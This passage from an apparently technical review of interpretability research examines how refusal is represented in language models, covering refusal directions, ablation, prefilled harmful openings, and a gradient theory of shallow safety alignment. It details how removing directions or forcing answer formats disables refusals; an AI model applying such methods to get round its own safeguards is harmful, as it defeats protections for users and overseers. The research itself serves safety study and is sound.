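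Claim 2 does not follow from claim 1, because a complicated mechanism can depend on one small part. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes such a mechanism in twelve models from six developers. An attention head in a middle layer responds to the content of the request and triggers heads in later layers, which push the output towards refusal. In larger models, groups of heads in neighbouring layers play each role. The middle-layer head supplies less than 1% of the direct contribution to the output, but disabling it would stop refusals, even though refusal also involves the later heads.

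### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested claim 2 by searching for other refusal directions. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a vector by gradient descent until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left its replies to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

They then searched for several perpendicular vectors at once, requiring that every mixture of them without negative weights also work. They call the resulting region a *concept cone*. If b₁ and b₂ span a two-dimensional cone, then 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ is also a refusal direction, as are infinitely many other mixtures. The mixture b₂ − b₁ might not be, because its two parts could work against each other.

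Wollschläger and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all of them. They judged each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring the attack success rate with each direction ablated. As the cones gained dimensions, their least effective directions became weaker, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

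Refusal directions are therefore not unique, even approximately. But perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism, because each layer computes its output from the results of earlier ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one also shrank the component along the other in later layers. The two could be successive stages of one process, in which case disabling either would stop refusal.

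They therefore introduced a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite.) They found several directions that nearly passed and still reduced refusal far more than random directions did. Each further direction tended to be less effective than the one before.

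In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these independent directions together steadily raised the attack success rate. Removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction alone. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers produced no such increase. This is the strongest evidence against claim 2, because removing more of the independent directions should have added little if they all acted on the same mechanism.

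Optimization can find directions that affect a model but play little part in its normal behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that input text alone could suppress one of the independent directions. This shows that the model can reach such a state without anyone editing its activations, but not that ordinary refusals rely on the direction. They also trained all the directions towards the same target replies, generated with the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of reply.

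### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, for instance because information is missing or because they lack an ability. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The set included crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice, as well as four kinds outside safety:

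- *incomplete* requests, which leave out something the model needs;
- *indeterminate* requests, which have no definite answer;
- *unsupported* requests, which call for an ability the model lacks, such as transcribing audio;
- *humanizing* requests, which treat the model as a person.

In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was 0.92 between crime and hate speech, but only 0.13 between general safety and incomplete requests. Sampling error cannot explain why the directions differ, since directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95. The directions are still clearly related, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

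The directions had much more similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them. They chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and each set included some that a model would normally refuse and some that it would normally answer. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both sets. The results were similar in Llama and Qwen, except that the direction for incomplete requests raised Llama's refusal rate to only 65% on harmful requests and 70% on harmless ones, and had no clear effect in Qwen.

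Any set of directions looks alike when refusal rates are near 100%, so weaker steering is more informative. With weak steering in Llama, the 11 directions gave refusal rates of 46–60% on harmful requests and 30–34% on harmless ones, compared with 44% and 26% without steering. All 11 had roughly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Overlap between the directions may partly explain this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 100 units along one also adds 50 units along the other.

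The clearest difference was in how the models refused. With the humanizing direction, all 25 refusals examined in Gemma cited the model's limited capabilities. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% described the request as unclear, and with the one for hate speech, 72% gave safety or ethical reasons. The styles were less distinct in Llama, where even the humanizing direction most often produced safety refusals.

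Joad and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) most specific to refused requests. Nearly 900 appeared on all 11 lists. They conclude that different refusals share a common core, with a smaller set of features that determine the style. The overlap may be somewhat inflated, because most of the lists used the same harmless requests for comparison.

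Ablating a direction revealed clearer differences between the kinds of refusal than adding one did. Joad and colleagues removed one safety-derived direction from Gemma and tested it on requests of each kind that the model had always refused before.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate after ablation |
|---|---|
| Crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 6% |
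| General safety | 11% |
| Incomplete | 34% |
| Indeterminate, unsupported, humanizing | 45% each |

The safety direction is therefore close to necessary for refusing harmful requests in Gemma, but not for refusal in general, although removing it also eliminated more than half of the other refusals. Claim 1 holds for the kind of refusal that Arditi and colleagues studied, but claim 2 fails once "refusal" includes declining for other reasons.

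A direction's effect also depends heavily on the requests used to compute it. Joad and colleagues ablated directions for single kinds of refusal in Gemma and tested the effect on a mixed set of requests that the model had refused. Most of these ablations stopped fewer than 5% of the refusals, and the best stopped 14%. Ablating directions computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped between 43% and 79% on average, depending on how the researchers chose the mixture. The weak results for single safety categories are hard to reconcile with the nearly complete effect of the safety-derived direction in the table. Contrasting some refused requests with some answered ones evidently does not guarantee a direction that controls refusal, which is why the selection step of Arditi and colleagues matters.

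### The effect of the training method

Whether refusal depends on one direction may also depend on how developers trained the model. The effect of the training method is hard to isolate in the models discussed so far in this section, because they also differ in data, size and architecture. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same three methods to each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B): plain SFT, SFT on written-out reasoning, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

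All runs used the same learning rate, a batch size of 128 and three epochs. The SFT runs used 20,000 examples, about 4,000 of them concerning safety, and took about 470 gradient steps each. ORPO needs paired replies, so it used a different set of 11,179 examples and took about 260 steps. The comparison between ORPO and SFT therefore reflects some effect of the data as well as the effect of the method.

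In all three models, the difference-in-means directions for the three methods diverged from one another and from the base model's. The plain SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine similarity between plain SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.80 to 0.72. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations peaked in the middle layers after plain SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after reasoning SFT.

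Nguyen and colleagues used *activation patching* to find which parts of each model contribute to refusal. They copied an activation from a run on a harmless request into a run on a harmful one, and measured how much this closed the gap between the logits for refusing and complying. The results depended on the architecture as well as the fine-tuning method. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after plain SFT and a single MLP block did after reasoning SFT, while after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks were most important under all three methods.

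The results of adding a direction were also less clear-cut than in the earlier experiments. Adding the refusal direction at high strength reduced accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions to nearly zero in all three versions of Llama, while accuracy in Gemma stayed almost constant. When Nguyen and colleagues added the direction in Gemma to make it refuse harmful requests more often, ASR fell by 18.8 points in the version trained with reasoning SFT but by only 8 points in the version trained with plain SFT.

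These results support the view that training methods produce different refusal mechanisms, but some of the differences could be chance because the study had only one training run for each combination of model and method. Repeating the evaluation of one Gemma model with the same settings changed the outcome for 7% of harmless prompts. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues did not ablate a direction throughout each model, so their study bears more on claim 2 than on claim 1. Refusal can have different internal structures and still stop when one direction is removed.

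*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting accounts. It studied how refusal weakens when engineers compress a model's stored activations to save memory, and found that models range from concentrated refusal, which fits the single-direction account, to distributed refusal, which fits the account with several perpendicular directions. It attributes this difference to post-training, not architecture. The results of Nguyen and colleagues also support the importance of training, but cast doubt on the claim that architecture has no influence.

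### What the direction means

Claim 3 has the least support. Difference-in-means compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. The two groups differ in both the harmfulness of the request and the model's refusal, so the method cannot separate these factors. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name. Other researchers have since found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

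Mistaken refusals offer one way to separate refusal from harmfulness, because the model refuses a harmless request. Joad and colleagues computed the direction between harmless requests that Gemma wrongly refused and harmless requests that it answered. If the usual refusal direction represented only refusal, the two directions should be similar. Their cosine similarity was about 0.1 in the largest sample and 0.39 with a smaller benchmark as the reference. The direction for mistaken refusals was less stable across samples, which would lower its similarity to any other direction, but probably not by this much.

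Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions from four chat models and measured how closely the activations of the corresponding base models aligned with them. Although nobody had trained the base models to refuse, their activations aligned much more closely with these directions on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The pattern was nearly the same in the chat models. Pretraining had therefore already produced this distinction, and safety training seems to have connected it to refusal.

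## Evidence that the direction sets the first output tokens

Removing the refusal direction may work by changing the first output tokens. If so, the two findings describe the same mechanism, one in the model's activations and the other in its output. This explanation is plausible because Arditi and colleagues found the direction at the template tokens just before the reply, and the model computes its first output token from the activation at the last of those tokens.

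The direction was chosen for its effect on the refusal margin, so part of its connection to the first output tokens follows from how it was chosen. The experiment also removed the direction throughout the reply, so it cannot show whether refusals stopped because the opening changed or because the direction was also missing later.

The proposed chain is:

recognition of harm → refusal direction → refusal margin → first token → rest of the reply.

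### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last template token. The model has read the whole request at both positions. The researchers formed one cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it answered. Harmful instructions that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster at the last instruction token, but closer to the harmless cluster at the last template token. Harmless instructions that it refused lay closer to the harmless cluster at the first position and closer to the harmful cluster at the second.

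The model therefore seems to detect harm by the end of the request and settle on refusal during the next few tokens. Chat models also refused much less often without the template tokens, although an unfamiliar format might weaken refusal for other reasons.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama-2, yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the directions' effects, they appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

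A reader of their blog post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction mostly encodes the output of refusal words, which depend on the context. Their results on harmful requests support this. The correct answer there was "Certainly", but the model answered "No" when they added the refusal direction. The direction evidently pushed the model towards a negative word whether or not that word was correct.

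The evidence that the harmfulness direction changes a model's judgement is less consistent. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test and reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share reversed was 23% at first but fell to zero in a stricter test that also compared the direction with random directions of the same size.

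### From harmfulness to the refusal direction

Reblitz-Richardson also used activation patching to test what refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B, using 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Copying one request's full activation into the other moved the model along the refusal direction. Copying only the component along a harm direction reproduced 33% of that movement. Copying 16 dimensions of the model's wider representation of moral content reproduced 24% of the movement, but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgement.

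Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore appears to depend more on a narrow signal of harm than on general moral judgement, though the confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral dimensions reproduced 85% of the movement and the harm direction 59%. The experiments intervened on the models, but they measured movement along an internal direction, not refusals. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one of the tests.

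A model can also detect harm without refusing. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated and otherwise altered harmful requests in 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused in 80% of the test conditions for high-resource languages such as English and Spanish, but in only 31% for Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. Linear classifiers still detected harm in these four languages with an AUROC of at least 0.85. Ifebi and colleagues concluded that the harmful activations had too small a component along the refusal direction to trigger refusal. This evidence is correlational because they did not test whether raising that component restored refusal. They also computed the direction from English requests only.

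### From the direction to the first token

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tracked how a refusal margin builds up inside the model. They applied the output matrix to the residual stream after each attention and MLP update, which gives a logit z for every token, and computed

score = ln Σ exp(z of refusal tokens) − ln Σ exp(z of compliance tokens).

Suppose "I" and "Sorry" have logits of 4 and 3, and "Sure" and "Here" have logits of 2 and 1. The score is 4.31 − 2.31 = 2.00. If an MLP update raises the logit of "I" to 5, the score becomes 2.81, so the update contributed 0.81 towards refusal.

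Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their aligned versions. Classifiers generally detected harm no better after post-training. But in all 18 pairs, the aligned model's MLP updates favoured refusal words on harmful requests, relative to harmless ones, more strongly than the base model's did. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the positive contributions in the aligned models, compared with 23% in the base models. Post-training seems to have mainly strengthened the step that turns recognition of harm into refusal words.

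In six reasoning models, this contribution stayed weak throughout the thinking and then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer. With thinking turned off, it was 13.9 at the same point. The location fits shallow alignment well, but the measurements stop where the answer starts, so we can't tell from them whether the contribution fades after the first few tokens.

Weng and colleagues also changed attention updates in earlier layers, which shifted the score. Restoring the original MLP updates in later layers undid much of the shift. This is evidence that attention affects the margin through the MLPs. But they did not remove the refusal direction, so it remains open whether this causal route runs through that direction.

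Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested the link between the direction and the first token more directly than the other experiments discussed here. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, they removed the direction and measured the first token, using questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5% of its refusals with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies, so they used the probability of "I" as a measure of refusal. Removing the direction lowered this probability on open-ended questions that the model usually refused.

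Their main experiment varied the question format. When they gave Llama a question with four options, the probability of "I" was about 0.5 on items that it mostly refused in open-ended form. Adding an instruction to answer with a single letter cut that probability to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The multiple-choice format also lowered the activations' cosine similarity to the refusal direction at layer 11, from 0.11–0.12 for the open-ended versions to about 0.035, compared with 0.03 for harmless prompts.

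The direction and the refusal opening therefore weakened together. This alone shows only a correlation, because the change of format could have affected each separately. Requiring a letter prevents a refusal at the first position, whatever the activations are.

To test for such competition, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The ten heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they cannot have caused the weaker alignment with the refusal direction at layer 11. The format seems both to keep the refusal signal low in the middle layers and to promote a letter in the late ones, which would explain why disabling the heads restored so little refusal.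 In Qwen3-8B, disabling the heads restored none, and the difference in alignment was much smaller.

A direction can also favour opening words directly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that separates admissions of ignorance from made-up answers. It applied the output matrix to this direction, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were all variants of "as", the usual first word of such admissions. This direction came from a trained classifier and concerns missing knowledge, not harm. The difference-in-means direction differed and included more about the topic of the question.

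The safety direction usually comes from the middle layers, so later layers must still turn it into words. In 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that "sorry" became the top prediction for its position only at block 22 or 23 of 28. This order is consistent with the direction setting the first output tokens, but the paper cautions that it does not show where the model decides to refuse.

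### From the first token to the rest of the reply

Qi and colleagues had already shown that base models tend to complete a refusal when given its opening. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how short that opening can be in aligned models. In a sample of 50 harmful requests, every refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I". Gu and colleagues then set the first token of each reply to one from the model's own earlier refusals and let the model generate the rest.

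This substantially reduced harmful output across four aligned models and eight kinds of attack. Replies to harmless requests remained largely useful, so the token does not cause refusal by itself. An aligned model can still follow "I" with "can help" if the request is harmless. On the open-ended questions of Epifantsev and colleagues, their counts imply that about 87% of Llama's replies beginning with "I" were refusals.

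The evidence for this link therefore comes from intervention, but a single token makes refusal likely rather than certain. The intervention also bypasses the activations that normally select the token, so it does not test the earlier links.

### Recognition of harm deep in a reply

The chain is incomplete without an explanation of why a model that has recognised harm continues a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues, who often restored refusal by re-inserting the assistant markers, also examined how the internal signal changes along the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, as the answer grew, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate at the re-inserted markers but harder to separate at the latest ordinary token. Markers from the chat template worked much better than a newline.

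The model therefore keeps the evidence of harm but combines it mainly at the kind of token where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. Re-insertion intervenes on the text and restores refusal, while the classifier results are correlational. In a DeepSeek reasoning model, re-insertion restored refusal less reliably, even though the classifier still detected nearly all the harmful answers.

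Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 reply tokens of Llama-3.1-8B and used them to measure both signals during replies to three kinds of successful attack. For two kinds, both signals were strong, although the attack had suppressed one of them in the prompt. The model still continued the harmful answer, and Chua and colleagues argue that the refusal signal came too late to change the reply. But they measured each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, so the signal may have been weaker over most of the reply.

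A refusal direction can act equally at every position and still affect the output mainly in the first tokens. Suppose it always adds 6 to the log-odds of refusal. At the opening, the log-odds without it are −3, so adding 6 raises the probability of refusal from 5% to 95%. Midway through an answer, the preceding text makes continuing the answer much more likely, and the log-odds without the direction are −12. Adding 6 then raises the probability of refusal from 0.0006% to only 0.25%. The KL divergence caused by the direction is about 2.7 at the opening and 0.012 midway.

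Zhang and colleagues' results at ordinary tokens suggest that the push may also weaken as the reply continues. Strengthening the direction midway could distinguish the two explanations. It should restore refusal if the push is merely too small, but not if the later layers no longer turn the direction into refusal words at those positions.

### Testing the links together

Intervention experiments support parts of the chain, but they used different models and measured different outcomes. Adding a harmfulness direction causes refusals, removing the refusal direction makes a refusal opening less likely, and fixing the opening token makes the rest of the reply safer. No published study appears to have tested all the links on the same requests in one model.

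One missing experiment is to repeat Qi and colleagues' KL measurement with the refusal direction removed. If the direction produces the early peak, removing it should bring the aligned model's first predictions much closer to the base model's and have little effect on the later ones. If the peak stays, much of it must come from other effects of chat training or other refusal mechanisms.

Another test is to remove the direction only at the template tokens, and separately only during the reply. If the direction causes refusal by setting the first output tokens, removing it at the template tokens should stop most refusals, and removing it during the reply should have little effect once the model has written "I cannot".

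Fine-tuning could in principle erase refusal by disrupting any step from recognizing a harmful request to producing the first words of the response. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on their internal representation of harmfulness. Training may therefore only need to change how the model turns that recognition into its first words.

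## The gradient theory of why safety training changes mainly the first tokens

Aligned models differ from their base models mostly in the first tokens of a reply, even though safety training can change every token. SFT computes a loss at each position of a refusal, and reinforcement learning scores the reply as a whole. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derived this pattern mathematically for training that scores whole replies. Lyu and colleagues derived it for SFT and DPO, which learn from written examples. If these arguments hold, shallow alignment is a normal result of how developers train models, and newer models will tend to share it unless the training objective changes.

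### Dividing a reply's harm among its tokens

Young starts with a function that gives every complete reply y a harm score between 0 and 1. Training minimises

λ × E[Harm(y)] + KL(model ‖ base model),

where the average runs over replies that the model itself writes and λ sets how much harm counts. The KL term keeps the model close to the base model.

The *conditional expected harm* after t tokens is the average harm of all the replies that the model might still write from that point:

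hₜ = E[ Harm(y) | y₁…yₜ ].

Before the first token, h₀ is the average harm of the model's replies to the request. After the last token, h is the actual score of the reply. Each token in between moves h up or down, and these moves average zero, because h already takes into account how likely each token was. The *harm information* at a position is the average squared move:

Iₜ = E[ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)² ].

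The harm information summed over all positions equals the variance of harm across replies. A position has a large share of this total if the choice of token there strongly affects whether the reply is harmful. The *harm horizon* is the last position with any harm information. Tokens after it can change the reply's wording but not its harm score.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) estimates h for real text to train a filter that stops harmful replies while a model is writing them. It samples 16 continuations of each partial reply from four models and averages a judge's scores for them. A reply that has only reached "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high score if most continuations would supply them. Nobody appears to have used this method to plot harm information by position, which would be the most direct test of Young's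 theory.

Young's main theorem gives the gradient of expected harm with respect to the model's weights:

∇E[Harm] = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ].

The term ∇ log P is the change in weights that would make a particular token more likely. The covariance measures whether the tokens that this change favours also lead to more harm. Training reduces harm at a position by moving probability from tokens with high h to tokens with low h. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, moving probability between them does not reduce harm. Then hₜ is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero and the position adds nothing to the gradient. This is the *zero-gradient theorem*, and it applies to every position beyond the harm horizon. If harm is almost settled, the gradient is weak rather than zero, and Young shows that its size is at most proportional to the square root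 of Iₜ.

A version of this effect occurred in Ma and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs. They sampled 16 replies to each conversation and compared each reply's reward with the others in its group. When all 16 refused or all 16 complied, the rewards did not vary, so the group contributed no gradient.

### A three-token example

Take a base model that writes three tokens in reply to a harmful request.

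- The first token opens an answer with probability 0.8 or a refusal with probability 0.2. A reply that opens with a refusal is always harmless.
- After an answer opening, the second token gives harmful detail with probability 0.9 or turns back with probability 0.1. Detail makes the harm score 1, and turning back makes it 0.
- The third token is a choice between two closing phrases and never affects harm.

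Expected harm starts at h₀ = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An answer opening raises it to 0.9, and a refusal opening lowers it to 0. The harm information at the first position is therefore

I₁ = 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.72)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.72)² = 0.130.

At the second position, h moves only if the reply opened with an answer. It then rises from 0.9 to 1 or falls from 0.9 to 0, so

I₂ = 0.8 × [0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)²] = 0.072.

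The third position has I₃ = 0. The total is 0.202, which matches the variance of harm, 0.72 × 0.28.

For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the covariance with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p) times the difference in h. The first position gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144. The second gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, which becomes 0.072 when multiplied by the 0.8 probability of reaching that position. The table also shows the gradients later in training, when the model opens with an answer only 5% of the time.

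| Position | Harm information at the start | Gradient at the start | Gradient at 5% answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.0045 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start of training, the gradient at the first position is twice as large as the gradient at the second. Once the model mostly refuses, it is more than nine times as large. The second token still determines whether an answer is harmful, but the model now rarely starts to answer, so it has few chances to learn to switch to refusing after it has started. On-policy training therefore tends to produce shallow alignment even if the first token does not fully determine whether the answer is harmful.

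### Why the rest of a refusal teaches little

SFT trains the model to imitate example refusals and has no harm score, so Young's gradient formula does not describe it. Lyu and colleagues base their explanation on *autoregressive consistency*, the tendency of a language model to continue a text in the way it began. They assume that for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives every next token in the training reply a probability above 1 − ε.

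A token that the model already predicts with near certainty has little to teach it, because the slope of the SFT loss has size 1 − p, where p is the correct token's probability. For a word with a probability of 0.99, the slope is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that each late token's contribution to the gradient is at most

C × √(2ε) / (1 − ε),

where C limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights.

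The DPO gradient combines the token gradients of a refusal with those of a harmful answer. If the base model predicts the late tokens of both with near certainty, those tokens contribute little to the gradient. Lyu and colleagues extend this result from one step to many by showing that each update changes the late predictions only slightly, so they remain nearly as certain at the next update.

Real base models are much less certain than this. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities that levelled off at about 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so it no longer shrinks the bound. An average probability of 0.5 also means an average slope of 0.5, about half the slope at a very surprising opening token. A refusal has many more late tokens than early ones, so together the late tokens could contribute more to the gradient than the opening does, although their effects may partly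 cancel.

Lyu and colleagues call their measurement support for a "soft" version of the assumption. They note that 0.5 is high for an exact word, because many other wordings would work equally well. That is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because late tokens then do produce a gradient. Much of that gradient presumably teaches the model which wording to use in a refusal that has already begun. The proof also limits the total distance the weights may move and assumes that training succeeds at the opening. It therefore gives conditions under which alignment would be shallow, but doesn't establish that real training meets them.

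A simpler reason to expect shallow alignment from SFT is that refusals in the training data never follow the start of a harmful answer. The twentieth token of a refusal, for example, always follows nineteen tokens of refusal. The examples therefore don't show the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer, so it can only learn this indirectly. This reason does not apply to DPO, which lowers the probability of harmful answers at every position.

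One experiment by Lyu and colleagues fits this account of SFT. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten more epochs on 256 harmful requests with ordinary refusals, mixed with harmless examples. When they supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued without a refusal phrase 75% of the time. With 100 tokens, the figure was 84%. More training of the same kind evidently did not teach the model to refuse once a harmful answer had begun.

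### Signal decay and base-favoured tokens

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to *signal decay*, a weakening of the gradient as the reply goes on. They argue that the longer contexts of later tokens dilute the gradient. They add that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the loss at many positions helps shape how the model processes those early tokens.

This explanation has less support than the other two. Bach and colleagues define a gradient magnitude for each position but report no measurements of it. Their argument would also apply to pretraining, which uses the same kind of token-by-token loss. If models learned late positions poorly under that loss, base models should be bad at predicting them, but Lyu and colleagues found that base models predicted the later tokens of a reply better than the first ones.

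To find where safety training is incomplete, Bach and colleagues look for *base-favoured tokens*, those that the base model considers more likely than the aligned model does. Their counts of these tokens for Llama 3 fell as the reply went on, for both harmful and harmless requests. But a token also becomes base-favoured when safety training successfully lowers its probability, and a model that training had left unchanged would have none. The falling count is therefore consistent with shallow alignment, but base-favoured tokens late in a reply are a sign that training changed the model there, not that its learning was incomplete.

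Their experiments are more informative than the counts. In one, they penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing. If the base model gave a token a logit of 5 and the aligned model gave it 3, a full penalty would subtract the difference of 2 and leave a logit of 1. This exaggerates whatever alignment changed. With the first four tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the penalty reduced ASR from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on eight of nine general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points, while the score on ToxiGen, a toxic language benchmark, fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

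The aligned model's predictions after a harmful opening must therefore still have differed from the base model's in a way relevant to safety, but the difference was too small to change the outcome by itself. The opening was only four tokens long, so the result may not extend to positions deep in an answer.

Bach and colleagues then trained models with a similar penalty on harmful examples. With longer harmful openings, the attack success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Training can therefore change a model's output at late positions when the loss targets them, but the penalty would probably work whether or not signal decay was the original cause.

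### Does the opening settle harm?

Young's explanation depends on early tokens determining whether a reply is harmful. Qi and colleagues supplied refusal openings to base models, and their results give rough estimates of h for refusals. The first two words produced most of the drop in harmful replies, but only longer openings brought the rate close to zero, so two words do not fully determine whether a reply is harmful.

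Collections of harmful replies also suggest an early horizon. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on another filter for model output, reports that harm began at the first token in 97.8% of 144,721 unsafe replies. Kavumba and colleagues report that the first sentence was the one marked as unsafe in 91% of 813 unsafe replies from a public benchmark.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. They show where harm began in replies that turned out to be harmful, but Young's theory concerns what else the model might have written after the same opening. The replies in the HaloGuard corpus are also synthetic, and many came from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering immediately.

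The first tokens do not always determine whether a reply refuses. About 7% of all replies in that corpus partly refused and partly complied, and a reply can open with "I can't help with that" and then give a procedure. In reasoning models, whether the model will refuse a borderline request can remain undecided well into the chain of thought, in which case the theory would predict a training signal at those later positions.

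The horizon also depends on how training scores harm. Young notes that a reward model may have its own horizon, unrelated to when a reply actually becomes harmful. The HaloGuard 2.0 filter shows how this could happen. Lenin and colleagues found that, before a second, corrective phase of training, its verdicts depended mainly on the request, and it correctly handled only 13.9% of matched pairs in which the same request had a safe and an unsafe reply. If developers used such a filter as the reward, the score would hardly vary with the reply, and the training signal would be weak at every position.

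### What shared weights change

Young also derives where the model ends up when training balances harm against the KL term. For small λ, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to λ²Iₜ, so positions with little harm information stay close to the base model. This would explain the measured KL profile. But the derivation treats each position as having its own parameters, whereas a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so an update that makes the opening safer will also change later predictions.

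In an appendix, Young works out the case of shared weights, where changes made for the opening can also raise the KL divergence above zero beyond the harm horizon. This fits Llama 3.1 better, since Bach and colleagues found a divergence of about 0.5 late in the reply. Young argues that such side effects are irrelevant to safety and predicts that an aligned model is about as unlikely as its base model to turn back from a harmful answer. Researchers could test this by measuring both the KL divergence and the probability of turning back at each position.

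Young's proof that the late changes are irrelevant is weaker than it sounds. It shows that they are uncorrelated with expected harm, but expected harm is constant beyond the horizon by definition, so nothing could correlate with it there. The proof also averages over replies that the model writes itself, so it doesn't cover harmful beginnings supplied by someone else, which is where resistance would matter.

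Experiments by Ma and colleagues help test this theory. In one version of their training, the reward depended only on whether the model's written decision was correct, provided that some reply followed. The zero-gradient theorem therefore implies that the wording of the reply contributes nothing to the gradient on average. Ma and colleagues then overwrote the decision with "comply" on harmful requests. This made untrained models much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones. The Llama model trained with this reward was about as safe as when it made its own decision.

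Training for an early decision also made the later reply safer, probably through the shared weights. Some of the effect could be noise, since the runs also updated the model on reply tokens, whose gradient is zero only on average. Either way, changes to later tokens can matter for safety even when the reward does not require them. How much they matter varies between models, since the trained Qwen3 model gained little resistance to harmful openings.

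In another variant, Ma and colleagues updated the model only on tokens up to the decision. The model remained robust to harmful conversations but refused more harmless requests. This supports the main part of Young's argument, that training an early choice can be enough if that choice determines the outcome.

### Rewarding the model for turning back

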